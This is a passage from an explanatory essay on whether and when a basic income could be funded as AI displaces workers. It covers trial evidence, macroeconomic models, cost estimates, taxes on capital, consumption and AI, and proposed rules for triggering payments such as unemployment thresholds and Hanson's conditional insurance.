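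Google's charity has helped to fund a randomised trial in the same region. According to Housing Solutions Lab's *Bay Area Thriving Families Study*, the trial is only for families with children who have been homeless and whose temporary help with rent is about to end. The plan was to give 450 families either $1,000 or $50 a month for a year. The results should help anyone designing support for homeless families, but a laid-off software developer with savings and a degree may respond quite differently to the payments.

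### What a small trial leaves out

The OpenResearch trial measured the effect of extra money on work but not the effect of higher taxes, because nobody paid a new tax to fund the payments. Under a national basic income, many people would pay about as much in extra tax as they received. Like the earners in the earlier example of 20 adults, they would have no extra money to let them work less, but they would keep less of each extra dollar they earned and might decide that overtime was no longer worth it. This tax effect might matter more for people on middle and high incomes.

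A trial is also too small to change wages or prices. OpenResearch spread its 1,000 recipients over 19 counties with millions of workers, so no employer had a reason to raise pay or improve conditions for the few who applied. If four of every 100 workers in those counties had quit, employers would have had to do one or the other, and some of the people who quit might have come back. Korinek and Juelfs expect extra income to improve jobs for everyone in this way, so the trial's finding that job quality didn't improve is not evidence against their argument.

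Cash payments could also raise prices. If every tenant in a city with too few homes had another $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more. In a study of one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 Kenyan families, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) found that local prices rose by only about 0.1%, while each dollar added about $2.50 to local output. But the money came from abroad, and many local businesses could easily serve more customers. Alaska's dividend also comes from outside the local economy, since the state's fund invests around the world. A national scheme funded by taxes would take money from some residents to pay others, so it would do less to create jobs.

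The third gap is that trials are temporary. People may be reluctant to leave a good job for a payment that ends in three years, so trials may understate the effect of a permanent one. Others may take time off because the payment will end, planning to return to work later, which would make trials overstate the effect. In the OpenResearch trial, the reduction in work grew over the three years but seemed to narrow towards the end, when recipients searched more for jobs. After the payments stopped, the remaining difference in employment was no longer statistically significant.

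Some evidence suggests that people treat temporary payments much like permanent ones. Under the standard economic theory of saving, someone who receives $1,000 a month for three years would spread the spending over the rest of their life. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that if recipients had done this, they would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only around $95 a month more than the comparison group. Instead they seem to have spent nearly all of it as it came, or used it to work less. A permanent payment might therefore not have a much larger effect at first than a temporary one of the same size, although it could still change whether people train for a career or when they retire.

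Kenya's long trial tests how expecting future payments affects people's decisions, because another group of villages received the same monthly amount for only two years. After two years both groups had received the same money, but the people with ten years of payments still to come had started more businesses. Knowing that the money would continue made them more willing to invest. This is encouraging for permanent payments, but the people in the trial were farmers and traders, and a call-centre worker has less scope to invest in the job.

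The trials are least informative about widespread job loss, the situation for which people most want a basic income. The OpenResearch payments ran during one of the tightest American labour markets in decades, so someone who quit could expect to find another job fairly easily. If jobs were scarce, people who had one might hold on to it, and people who had none would have no work to give up. Both would make the measured effect on work smaller. But living without work might carry less stigma if many people were doing it, so more people might choose it. No trial in a country with plenty of jobs can show which effect would be larger.

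### Models of a whole economy

No government has paid everyone a large basic income for as long as a generation, so economists have tried to calculate what would happen using models of an economy. In these models, people of different ages and earnings decide how much to work and save, and wages, interest rates and taxes adjust. Economists then add a basic income and see who ends up better off.

The most discouraging of these models, from Daruich and Fernández's *Universal Basic Income* (2024), also includes the next generation. In this model, a basic income causes large welfare losses under several different funding methods. An earlier version of the paper found that older adults gain while younger adults and future generations lose. Daruich and Fernández removed one part of the model at a time and traced most of the harm to parents' decisions about how much to invest in their children's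 skills.

The tax that pays for a basic income makes education less rewarding. Suppose a degree raises someone's pay from $40,000 to $60,000 a year. They keep $15,000 of the extra $20,000 if the government taxes it at 25%, but only $10,000 if the rate is 50% to pay for a basic income. Some parents will then put less time and money into their children's education, and fewer children will go to college. Those children will earn less as adults, which leaves less income to tax. If taxable income falls by 10%, a 20% tax has to rise to about 22% to raise the same amount, which makes education even less rewarding.

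Cash might also help children whose parents could not otherwise afford to invest in them. The model includes this benefit, because people in it cannot borrow freely, but the harm from taxes outweighs it. The OpenResearch trial provides limited evidence on the benefit. Parents who got the larger payment spent more on their children, but Vivalt and colleagues report no substantial improvement in how the children did at school. The trial's three years were too short to show how the children will do as adults, and it had no tax to discourage anyone from studying.

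Blei, who summarised the research for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, quotes the economist Gustavo Ventura's view that recent models show a basic income to be "generically a bad idea". In a model Ventura built with Nezih Guner and Remzi Kaygusuz (2023), a basic income did no better than the existing American system, but a negative income tax could do better when the government also replaced the present income tax with a single flat rate. Since a negative income tax and a basic income can leave everyone with the same amount of money, the difference in results must come largely from the taxes that went with them.

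André Luduvice's *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (2024) reached a more favourable result for a large payment. Luduvice considered two reforms. The first divides current US spending on income support equally among everyone. People who lose targeted benefits save more because they can no longer count on that help in a bad year, and the extra savings raise investment and output. But welfare falls while the economy adjusts, because people are less secure. The second reform pays $1,000 a month, funded by a higher tax on consumption. People work less and output falls, but welfare rises because the payment protects people against bad luck and shares income more equally.

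So a basic income can make an economy smaller and its people better off, or the reverse, and judging it by employment alone would miss this. Luduvice's large payment probably does better than Daruich and Fernández's mainly because the two models treat children differently. Luduvice's workers become more skilled through experience on the job, but their parents do not decide how skilled they are when they start, so the model leaves out what Daruich and Fernández found to be the largest source of harm. The choice of tax may matter too, although Daruich and Fernández found losses with every tax they tried.

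None of these models was designed for an economy that needs few workers. Daruich and Fernández come closest, modelling automation as a higher risk of losing work. They suggested in the 2020 version of their paper that a basic income might be useful as a transitional policy for people whose skills become obsolete and who cannot easily retrain, while better education prepares later generations for the jobs that remain. This is almost the opposite of waiting and then paying everyone permanently. They assume that there will be jobs for skilled people.

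If machines could do nearly all work for less than people need to live on, a degree would no longer raise anyone's pay by much, so a tax could hardly make it less worthwhile. People might still want an education for other reasons. The largest harm in Daruich and Fernández's model would then mostly disappear, as would the harm from people quitting their jobs. While education still raises pay, their result is a serious argument against a large permanent basic income funded by high taxes. It is a much weaker argument against a small one, because a 2% tax would take only $400 of the $20,000 a year that the degree adds.

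## When a basic income could be paid for

A country may need a basic income before it can afford one. If an AI system costing $55,000 a year replaces a worker who cost $60,000, the economy gains only $5,000, much less than the worker needs to live on. A country could also be able to afford a basic income before it needs one, if AI makes its owners enormously rich while most people still have jobs. Which happens first depends on how much a basic income costs and how much of the income from AI the government can collect.

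### Gross and net cost

Giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. Dynan and colleagues point out that this is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest, even though $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

The $5 trillion is the gross cost, the total the government would pay out. The net cost is smaller because most people would return some or all of their payment in higher taxes. In the table, five adults each receive $16,000 and pay a new 50% tax on their other income until they have repaid the full $16,000, which happens at an income of $32,000.

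| Other income | Payment | New tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| $16,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $32,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$80,000** | **$56,000** | **$24,000** |

The gross cost is $80,000 and the net cost is $24,000. The new tax does not cover this $24,000, so the government would have to raise it another way, most likely from the two people with the highest incomes.

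In *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967–2024*, Rossbach and Widerquist (2026) applied the same rules to American households, with $16,000 for each adult and $8,000 for each child. The gross cost was $4.86 trillion, but the net cost was $784 billion, or 2.67% of GDP. About a third of Americans would gain. In *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), Widerquist had estimated a net cost of $539 billion for a smaller payment, using averages for broad income groups. For 2024, that method gives a net cost $177 billion lower than the newer method does.

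The net cost is a good measure of how much money would move from some people to others, but it doesn't reliably show how much the taxes would discourage work. A single person earning $30,000 already pays about 20 cents in federal tax on each extra dollar, and would pay about 70 cents with the new tax. Rossbach and Widerquist acknowledge these high rates but do not estimate how many people would work less. A lower rate would discourage work less, but people would then keep more of the payment and the net cost would rise.

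More realistic rules would also raise the figure. Rossbach and Widerquist pool household income, so a surgeon earning $300,000 and a partner who earns nothing would gain nothing as a household. If the tax applied to individuals, the partner would keep the full $16,000. They also tax existing benefits. A retiree with $16,000 a year from Social Security would receive another $16,000 but pay back $8,000, which many retirees would probably resist.

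The net cost rises when people lose their jobs. If the person earning $60,000 in the table lost that income, the gross cost would stay at $80,000, but the net cost would rise from $24,000 to $40,000, and only one person would have an income high enough to help pay it. By Rossbach and Widerquist's method, the net cost would have risen from 3.9% of American GDP in 2005 to 4.4% in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis.

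The net cost of a basic income rises as more people need it. If 10 million Americans who lived alone and earned over $32,000 lost all their income, the net cost would rise by $160 billion, or about a fifth.

Economic growth has had a larger effect in the other direction. Rossbach and Widerquist calculate that the net cost of a basic income fell from 9.35% of GDP in 1967 to 2.67% in 2024, mainly because the payment rose only with prices while the economy grew much faster. If AI speeds up growth, a payment at today's poverty line will become easier to afford, but one that rose with average incomes would not get cheaper in the same way.

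### How job losses reduce tax revenue

Rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing wages. Taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Wossnig, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, 2026). Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that this revenue may shrink just when more people need help.

Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year, including $20,000 in taxes, and a firm replaces the worker with AI that produces the same output. The $60,000 now goes to the firm's owners and the AI company. If the government taxes that income at 15%, it collects $9,000 instead of $20,000. To still collect $20,000, it would need the AI to generate about $133,000 of income, more than twice the original $60,000. To also give the worker $12,000 a year, it would need the AI to generate about $213,000.

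Competition might leave even less to tax, because firms that use AI may have to cut their prices instead of keeping the savings as profit. Lower prices would at least let each dollar of a basic income buy more.

### Why income from capital brings in less tax

The 15% rate comes from Dynan and colleagues, who built it up from several taxes:

1. New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a tax rate of about 10%. The rate is 21% for buildings but only 6% for equipment, such as computer chips.
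2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%. A company pays 21% of its profit in corporate tax, and its shareholders then pay about 9% of the rest.
3. If half of the new income from AI falls into each group, the average is 19%. Dynan and colleagues reduce this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

The richest fifth of American households pay an average of 25.9% of their total income in federal tax. The table shows how much difference the tax rate would make under permanent displacement, the scenario in which all the gains from AI go to owners of capital. It applies the growth in that scenario to an economy of $30 trillion, slightly larger than America's in 2024.

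| Years from now | Extra income from AI | Revenue at 15% | Revenue at 25.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.7 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 20 | $6.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 30 | $10.5 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

Even after 30 years, a government would have to take almost half of the extra income to cover a gross cost of $5 trillion. But the net cost of Rossbach and Widerquist's plan would be about $940 billion a year if 10 million people had lost their incomes, and a 15% tax on the extra income would raise that much after 20 years.

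However, Dynan and colleagues already count this extra revenue in their projections, and federal debt still rises from 101% of GDP to about 126%. A government that spent the revenue on a basic income would have to borrow more, cut other spending or raise taxes.

### Nayebi's threshold

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has tried to calculate how productive AI would have to become to fund a large universal payment. The calculation, in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026), comes down to one equation:

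public revenue from AI, as a share of GDP = Θ × (1 − c) × R(γ)

- γ is how productive AI is at the tasks machines can do, compared with automation before AI. A γ of 2 means twice as productive.
- R(γ) is the income that goes to the owners of AI and other automated capital, as a share of GDP. It depends partly on the share of tasks that machines can do, which Nayebi sets at 42%.
- c is the share of that income that goes on running costs, such as computing power and safety measures. Nayebi uses 60%, drawing on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs.
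- Θ is public capture, the share of the remaining income that the state obtains through taxes, ownership or other claims. Nayebi uses 14.5%, the effective rate of American corporate tax.

Paying each American adult about $12,000 a year would take 11% of GDP. With Nayebi's figures, AI income (R) is about 14% of GDP when γ is 1. Running costs take 60% of R, and the state gets 14.5% of the rest. The state's share is therefore 5.8% of R, or 0.8% of GDP, and it needs about 13.5 times as much. In the model, R rises with γ to the power of about 1.5, so γ has to reach 5.6. This threshold would be 4.8 if running costs were 50%, and 7.6 if they were 75%.

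Raising public capture to 33% lowers the threshold to 3.2. Further increases have less effect, and even taking all the income left after costs would lower it only to about 1.6. A smaller payment also lowers the threshold. Nayebi multiplies the threshold by (b ÷ 11%)^0.66, where b is the new payment as a share of GDP. At present capture, a payment of 5% of GDP gives a threshold of 3.3.

The last column of the table shows how large AI income would have to be in each case. This is the payment divided by the share of AI income that the state receives.

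| Payment, share of GDP | Public capture | Threshold for γ | AI income needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 11% | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.9 | 38% |

The first row is impossible because AI income cannot be larger than the whole economy. A state that gets 5.8% of AI income cannot collect more than 5.8% of GDP, however productive AI becomes. Nayebi's best-known estimate, that AI must become roughly five to seven times as productive, is therefore wrong. Correcting it strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that the public share of AI income matters at least as much as better AI. If that share and AI's costs stayed at present levels, AI could fund $12,000 per adult only if the economy nearly doubled while the payment stayed the same, which would bring the total cost of the payments below 5.8% of GDP.

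Another flaw in the equation for output is that a higher γ reduces total output if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same. This happens because a higher γ gives automated tasks more weight without making the machines produce more. The thresholds are useful for comparing tax systems, but they are not reliable targets for AI.

Nayebi also uses the gross cost. If AI had to cover only Rossbach and Widerquist's net cost of 2.67% of GDP, the same method would give a threshold of about 2.2 at present capture, with AI income at 46% of GDP. But if AI earned that much, many more people might be out of work, which would raise the net cost.

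Nayebi does not say when AI will cross any of these thresholds. That would require a forecast of γ, which nobody yet measures. METR's time horizons are at best an early indicator, because an AI that can do tasks 27 times as long is not necessarily 27 times as productive. The model leaves out new kinds of work, differences between households, and companies' efforts to move profits abroad. It also does not show how much investment a higher tax would discourage.

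### Taxes on capital

The most direct way to raise public capture is to tax capital more. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposal by the law professor Zachary Liscow that would work within the existing American system. It would restore higher corporate and top income tax rates, and end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset. Others want an annual tax on wealth, though it is unclear whether the US Constitution allows a federal one.

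The main objection to taxing capital is that it can move abroad. If one country raises taxes alone, investors may build data centres elsewhere, and the country would lose revenue and growth. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect tax havens and creative accounting to make many capital taxes ineffective unless countries cooperate.

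Such taxes could still raise revenue despite capital flight. In Wossnig's model, which draws on research into how rich people respond to wealth taxes, a 5% annual tax would lead owners to move about 10% of household shareholdings abroad and shelter about 4% of the rest. The government would still collect about 87% of what it would have received if nobody had reacted. Company profits may be harder to tax, since a multinational can shift them on paper without moving people or machines. A government that owned shares through a sovereign wealth fund would avoid some of this problem.

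### Taxes on consumption

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on consumption may become the main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. A sales tax depends on where customers live, so a company cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. A tax held at a steady rate also does little to discourage investment, because people pay it only when they spend. Dynan and colleagues add that a consumption tax could reach fortunes that AI had already created but their owners had not yet spent.

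People usually object to consumption taxes because they fall hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they get, but a basic income can more than make up for this. Suppose a tax takes 20% of all spending. A cashier who spends all of a $30,000 income pays $6,000, or 20% of it. An investor who spends $1 million of a $10 million income pays $200,000, or 2%. If the tax pays for a basic income of $12,000, the cashier still comes out about $6,000 ahead. The tax's larger weakness is that an investor who never spends the other $9 million never pays tax on it, and can still use it to buy companies and political influence.

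A tax on human consumption may also fail at a later stage, when AI systems use most of what the economy produces to build more machines. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a natural resource. A government that takes too much from a growing AI economy leaves less to tax later, just as a fleet that catches too many fish leaves fewer to breed. The best tax rate depends on how much people value income now over income in the future, and people who have just lost their jobs may not want to wait.

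### Taxes on AI

Several American proposals from 2026 would tax AI directly. Wossnig lists the investor Mark Cuban's proposed charge on each token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes) and a 10% surcharge on token fees proposed by Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo. Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. These taxes would not fund much of a basic income. If AI companies sold $1 trillion of services a year, Amodei's levy would raise $30 billion, or about $110 for each American adult.

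Wossnig, drawing on a critique by Dave Friedman, describes two further problems with a fixed charge per token. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce their tax by using larger ones. The price of tokens has also fallen about 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a tax of $1 adds 10%, but if the price fell to 5 cents the next year, the same tax would be 20 times the price. A levy on revenue avoids both problems, but if it applied only to American companies, customers could switch to foreign ones.

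Korinek and Lockwood argue in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that governments should tax AI services for consumers differently from AI that firms use as productive capital. A tax on an AI companion works like an ordinary sales tax, whereas a tax on AI that designs medicines makes new medicines more expensive to develop.

### How the choice of tax affects inequality

Growiec and colleagues point out that a basic income alone does not change the dollar gaps between people's incomes, because everyone receives the same amount. They conclude that its effect on inequality depends on how the government pays for it. Dollar gaps are a narrow measure of inequality, since $12,000 matters far more to someone with $10,000 than to someone with $1 million, but the choice of tax is still very important.

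Suppose a worker earns $40,000 in wages, and an owner earns the same wage plus $120,000 from capital. The worker spends all of the $40,000, and the owner spends half of the $160,000. The government gives each of them $12,000 and raises the $24,000 in one of three ways.

| How the government raises $24,000 | Worker's income after tax | Owner's income after tax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No basic income or new tax | $40,000 | $160,000 | $120,000 |
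| 30% tax on wages | $40,000 | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| 20% tax on spending | $44,000 | $156,000 | $112,000 |
| 20% tax on income from capital | $52,000 | $148,000 | $96,000 |

The wage tax takes $12,000 from each person and gives it back. It would still help someone with no job, but it would not share the gains from AI with people who work. The tax on capital narrows the gap three times as much as the tax on spending.

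Growiec and colleagues expect this advantage to grow. They argue that if AI can do all essential work, the scarce resource will be the computers and robots that run it, because software is easy to copy. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of physical capital. A tax on tokens might raise a lot at first but would eventually raise almost nothing, while a tax on machines would raise more and more.

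Land and electricity are also attractive to tax, since land cannot move abroad and electricity use is easy to measure. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of total income, so these taxes could not fund a large payment for a long time. They also discuss a plan to auction permits for building computers and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to avoid.

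### Countries without AI companies

A country can lose jobs to AI without having any AI companies to tax. Wossnig models a country like Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company. The company charges British firms licence fees well above its costs, and this extra profit comes to about 13% of Britain's output a year. British corporate tax collects almost none of it, because firms can deduct the fees from their taxable profits. The company uses the money to buy British assets, and eventually foreigners own more than two-thirds of the country's capital.

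| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are in Britain, but most of the profit comes from the software. A levy on AI revenue works much better. In today's Britain, 3.7% of output would be about £1,600 per person a year, a useful supplement but not enough to live on. Britain already has a 2% tax on the revenue of some digital companies, and such taxes have caused disputes with the United States. Tax treaties also limit the rates countries can charge on licence fees.

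Wossnig assumed the 13% figure rather than estimating it from data. The figure also conflicts with Growiec and colleagues' view that income from AI software will gradually disappear. They differ largely over competition. If many companies offer equally good models, prices will fall close to the cost of running them, and importing countries will get cheap AI. If a few companies stay ahead, they can keep charging high fees.

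Countries that export services could be in a worse position than Britain. If an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with an American chatbot, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, but nobody there has bought any AI, so a Philippine levy on AI revenue would collect nothing from the change. Nayebi mentions treaties and internationally governed funds as ways to share the money, but the countries that would have to give some of it up would need to agree. A poorer country could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies, but it would have to find the money before job losses reduced its revenue.

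## Rules for deciding when payments should start

A legislature such as Congress could pass a law now under which payments begin once unemployment, or another measure, crosses a threshold. People would then not have to wait months or years for a new law when they need the payments. But someone has to choose the measure, the threshold and how long the measure must stay past it, and a bad choice could start payments for the wrong reason or never start them.

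### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

The most detailed proposal is the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It uses the American unemployment rate as "the primary trigger" because the rate is familiar, regularly measured and closely tied to the health of the job market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company adds that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is the strongest sign that much of society is missing out on AI's gains.

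| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, possible limits on how fast firms replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, with a basic income as one option |

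The investment accounts come first because they need years to grow.

Anthropic suggests automatic payments only for extensions of unemployment insurance. Any other payments, including a basic income, would need a new decision, even if the highest threshold were crossed. For that level, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", and it lists a basic income alongside sovereign wealth funds and shares in AI companies.

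The starting point of the highest level is also unclear. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and Gizmodo assumes that Anthropic means something higher than that. On this reading, unemployment of 20%, or 34 million people, would still belong to the middle level. Anthropic also describes unemployment at levels "never before sustained", which suggests that duration matters, but it does not say how many months would count. The 1930s would be hard to exceed in duration too, since Dynan and colleagues note that unemployment was above 14% in every year from 1931 to 1940.

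The 10% threshold has a better record. American unemployment has reached 10% three times since the Second World War, in 1982–83, briefly in 2009, and in 2020. All three were recessions, and most of the jobs came back, so temporary support was the right response.

Anthropic warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one. A tax credit for keeping staff may save jobs that will soon be useful again, but in a lasting shock it would pay firms to employ people for work that machines do more cheaply. A government therefore has to work out which kind of shock it faces. Output is one clue. It falls in a recession, whereas Anthropic's highest level combines extreme unemployment with record output. But output can mislead during a slow recovery. By 2011, American output had passed its peak before the financial crisis, while unemployment was still around 9%.

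The framework also offers a way to reach something like a basic income without setting a single starting date. As unemployment insurance lasts longer, Anthropic would move everyone's benefit towards a common floor. Suppose two people lose jobs that paid $80,000 and $30,000, and at first each receives half their old wage, or $40,000 and $15,000. After two years, both might receive $18,000. Anthropic would also widen support to people who never qualified for unemployment insurance, such as graduates who cannot find a first job. This support would still be targeted, because people with good jobs would not receive it, but a government could turn it into a basic income by including them.

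### OpenAI's undefined thresholds

OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy in April 2026. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The extra support would phase out when conditions stabilise, according to Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”*.

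The summary does not say which figure would trigger the support, at what level, or who would decide whether AI was the cause. On the page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser on AI, thinks most of them are old. Feliz told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that the problem is "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms".

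Disruption caused by AI would be especially difficult to measure. The Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts showed that the share of announced job cuts that employers blame on AI can rise several-fold in a month, although AI barely changes in that time. If a high figure led to a tax on AI, firms that use it would have a reason to blame something else. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that OpenAI's plan to help workers after "industry-specific displacement" could repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The overall unemployment rate avoids this problem because it counts unemployed people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

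### Triggers for jobs and for capital

Dynan and colleagues suggest two triggers. If unemployment stayed above a threshold, a programme like Trade Adjustment Assistance would begin. If capital's share of national income rose above a threshold, the government would begin buying shares in companies. They do not give values for these thresholds. Neither trigger would start a basic income, though Congress could tie basic income payments to either one.

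Requiring unemployment to stay high would screen out short recessions. The capital trigger would cover the case where profits soar but most people keep their jobs. Dynan and colleagues also consider starting small versions of both programmes now and enlarging them if necessary. They think the downside might be modest even if AI doesn't make the programmes necessary, because trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers.

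### Automatic rules that already exist

The United States has had a trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Under the Extended Benefits programme, workers who have used up their regular benefits can usually get up to 13 more weeks when unemployment in their state is high and rising. The standard rule has two conditions:

- The insured unemployment rate, which is the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks.
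- That average is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

States can add a rule based on the ordinary unemployment rate. It takes effect when the three-month average is at least 6.5% and at least 1.1 times the average for the same months in either of the previous two years. If the average reaches 8%, workers can get 20 extra weeks of benefits.

Anthropic notes that these triggers can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Part of the problem is that people stop counting as insured claimants when their regular benefits run out. If 60 of 1,000 insured workers are claiming, the rate is 6%. If 25 of them then use up their benefits, the rate drops to 3.5%, even though all 60 are still out of work.

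The requirement that unemployment be rising is a bigger problem in a lasting shortage of jobs. If unemployment went to 12% and stayed there, after two years it would no longer count as rising, and the extra weeks of unemployment benefits would end. Congress faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis and temporarily let states compare unemployment with its level three years earlier.

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster rule for starting automatic payments to individuals early in a recession. Payments would begin when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. Economists now use the Sahm rule to detect recessions, but Congress has never attached payments to it.

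The rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose to 4.3% and no recession followed. Sahm explained at the time that unemployment had risen partly because more people, including many immigrants, were looking for work. A single unnecessary payment would have cost fairly little, but starting a permanent programme on that signal would have been expensive. The rule would also miss a slow change. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year, it would go from 4% to 8% in a decade without ever meeting the condition.

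### Hanson's insurance

The economist Robin Hanson would have people buy protection from investors, so that it did not depend on future politicians. The plan, from Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, works like this:

1. Define the event to insure against, E. Hanson's example is that labour force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a fixed date.
2. Collect assets, A, that should hold their value whether or not E happens, such as funds that own shares, bonds and property around the world.
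3. Split each asset into two claims. "A if E" turns into the asset if E happens by the date, and otherwise becomes worthless. "A if not E" does the reverse.
4. Sell "A if E" to workers, perhaps a little at a time, and "A if not E" to investors.
5. If E happens, workers own the assets and can sell them to live on. If E starts to look likely, their claims rise in price, so people who lose their jobs early can sell then.
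6. If the date passes without E, the investors own the assets. Before that, workers switch to claims with a later date.

Exactly one of the two claims will pay, so together they must be worth the same as the asset:

p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

Suppose an asset A costs $1,000. A worker pays $50 for "A if E", which gives the worker the asset if event E happens, and an investor pays the other $950. If E does not happen, the investor gets the asset for $950, and the worker's $50 was the premium.

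Hanson would also use the prices as a forecast. Here "A if E" costs 5% of the asset's price, which suggests a 5% chance of E. But the price also depends on what the assets would be worth afterwards. If E had a 5% chance, and the assets would be worth four times as much with E as without it, "A if E" would cost about 17% of the asset's price. Workers who feared E might pay even more. A sudden rise in the price would be a useful warning, but the price would not be a reliable estimate of E's probability.

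Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about 1% of the wage, or $300 a year. That is the fair price for a single payout of $30,000, which replaces one year's pay. To replace the wage permanently from a 4% return, a worker would need a payout of $750,000, and insuring against the same risk would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of the wage. If automation raised returns to 10%, the worker would need only $300,000, and the insurance would cost $3,000 a year. Cheaper goods would reduce the amount needed further. As Hanson points out, the insurance also costs less if the risk is below 1% a year.

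An ordinary insurer that promised to pay every worker at once would go bankrupt. Hanson's plan avoids this because the assets are set aside from the start. Paying $30,000 to each of about 160 million American workers would take $4.8 trillion. Paying each $750,000 would take $120 trillion, well above the roughly $75 trillion value of all the companies on American stock exchanges. If E made the assets five times as valuable, setting aside $24 trillion at today's prices would cover the larger payout. But investors would then be giving up the assets when they were worth most, and would charge workers more for that.

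With the assets already in a fund, the greater danger is that a government facing mass unemployment might tax or seize them to support people who had no insurance. There could also be a dispute about whether E had happened, because trillions of dollars would depend on one official statistic, with a payout if participation was 9.9% but not if it was 10.1%.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment made society worse. Hanson replied that society would worsen less if more people had insurance. This reply depends on many people being insured, and Hanson admits he has persuaded nobody so far, even among people who say they are very worried about AI. Regulations may also forbid selling such claims to ordinary workers. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy them for their employees, and cities for their residents. If a national government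 bought the same amount for every adult, it would in effect be prepaying for a basic income that starts only if E happens.

### Comparing the rules in four futures

The table describes four futures for the United States. The permanent displacement scenario applies one from Dynan and colleagues to recent figures, and the other three are invented. "Workers' share" means the labour share.

| Future | Unemployment | Participation | Workers' share |
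|---|---|---|---|
| Deep recession | 4% to 11% in one year, then down 2 points a year to 5% | 62% to 61%, then back | About 50% |
| Slow fall in participation | 4% throughout | 62% to 52% over 20 years | 50% to 42% |
| Falling wages | 4% throughout | 62% throughout | 50% to 32% over 10 years |
| Permanent displacement | 4% to 6% over 30 years | 62% to 58% over 30 years | 50% to 35% |

In the falling-wage scenario, pay drops by 20% while the economy grows by 25%. Dynan and colleagues give no thresholds, so the next table uses unemployment above 7% for two years and a capital share above 60%. The capital share here is the share of all income that does not go to workers.

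| Rule | Deep recession | Slow fall in participation | Falling wages | Permanent displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Within 3 months | Never | Never | Never |
| Extended Benefits, 6.5% rule | Within 6 months | Never | Never | Never |
| Anthropic, 10% | After 10 months | Never | Never | Never |
| Anthropic, above historical peaks | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Unemployment above 7% for two years | After 29 months | Never | Never | Never |
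| Capital share above 60% | Never | Never | After 5 years | After about 20 years |
| Hanson's event | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The rules based on unemployment mostly respond to the recession, for which temporary benefits are enough, and don't respond to any of the lasting changes. Even in the recession, their timing can be poor. Extended Benefits would stop after about 30 months, with unemployment still at 8%. The two-year rule would start payments at about the same time, when the recovery was well under way.

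In the permanent displacement scenario, unemployment would stay well below Anthropic's 10% threshold. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so a rise of two points would bring it to 6.2%. Most people who lose work in this scenario stop looking for it, so they aren't counted as unemployed. If everyone who left the labour force had kept looking, unemployment would be about 12%. The same job losses could therefore put unemployment above or below the threshold, depending on whether people kept looking for work.

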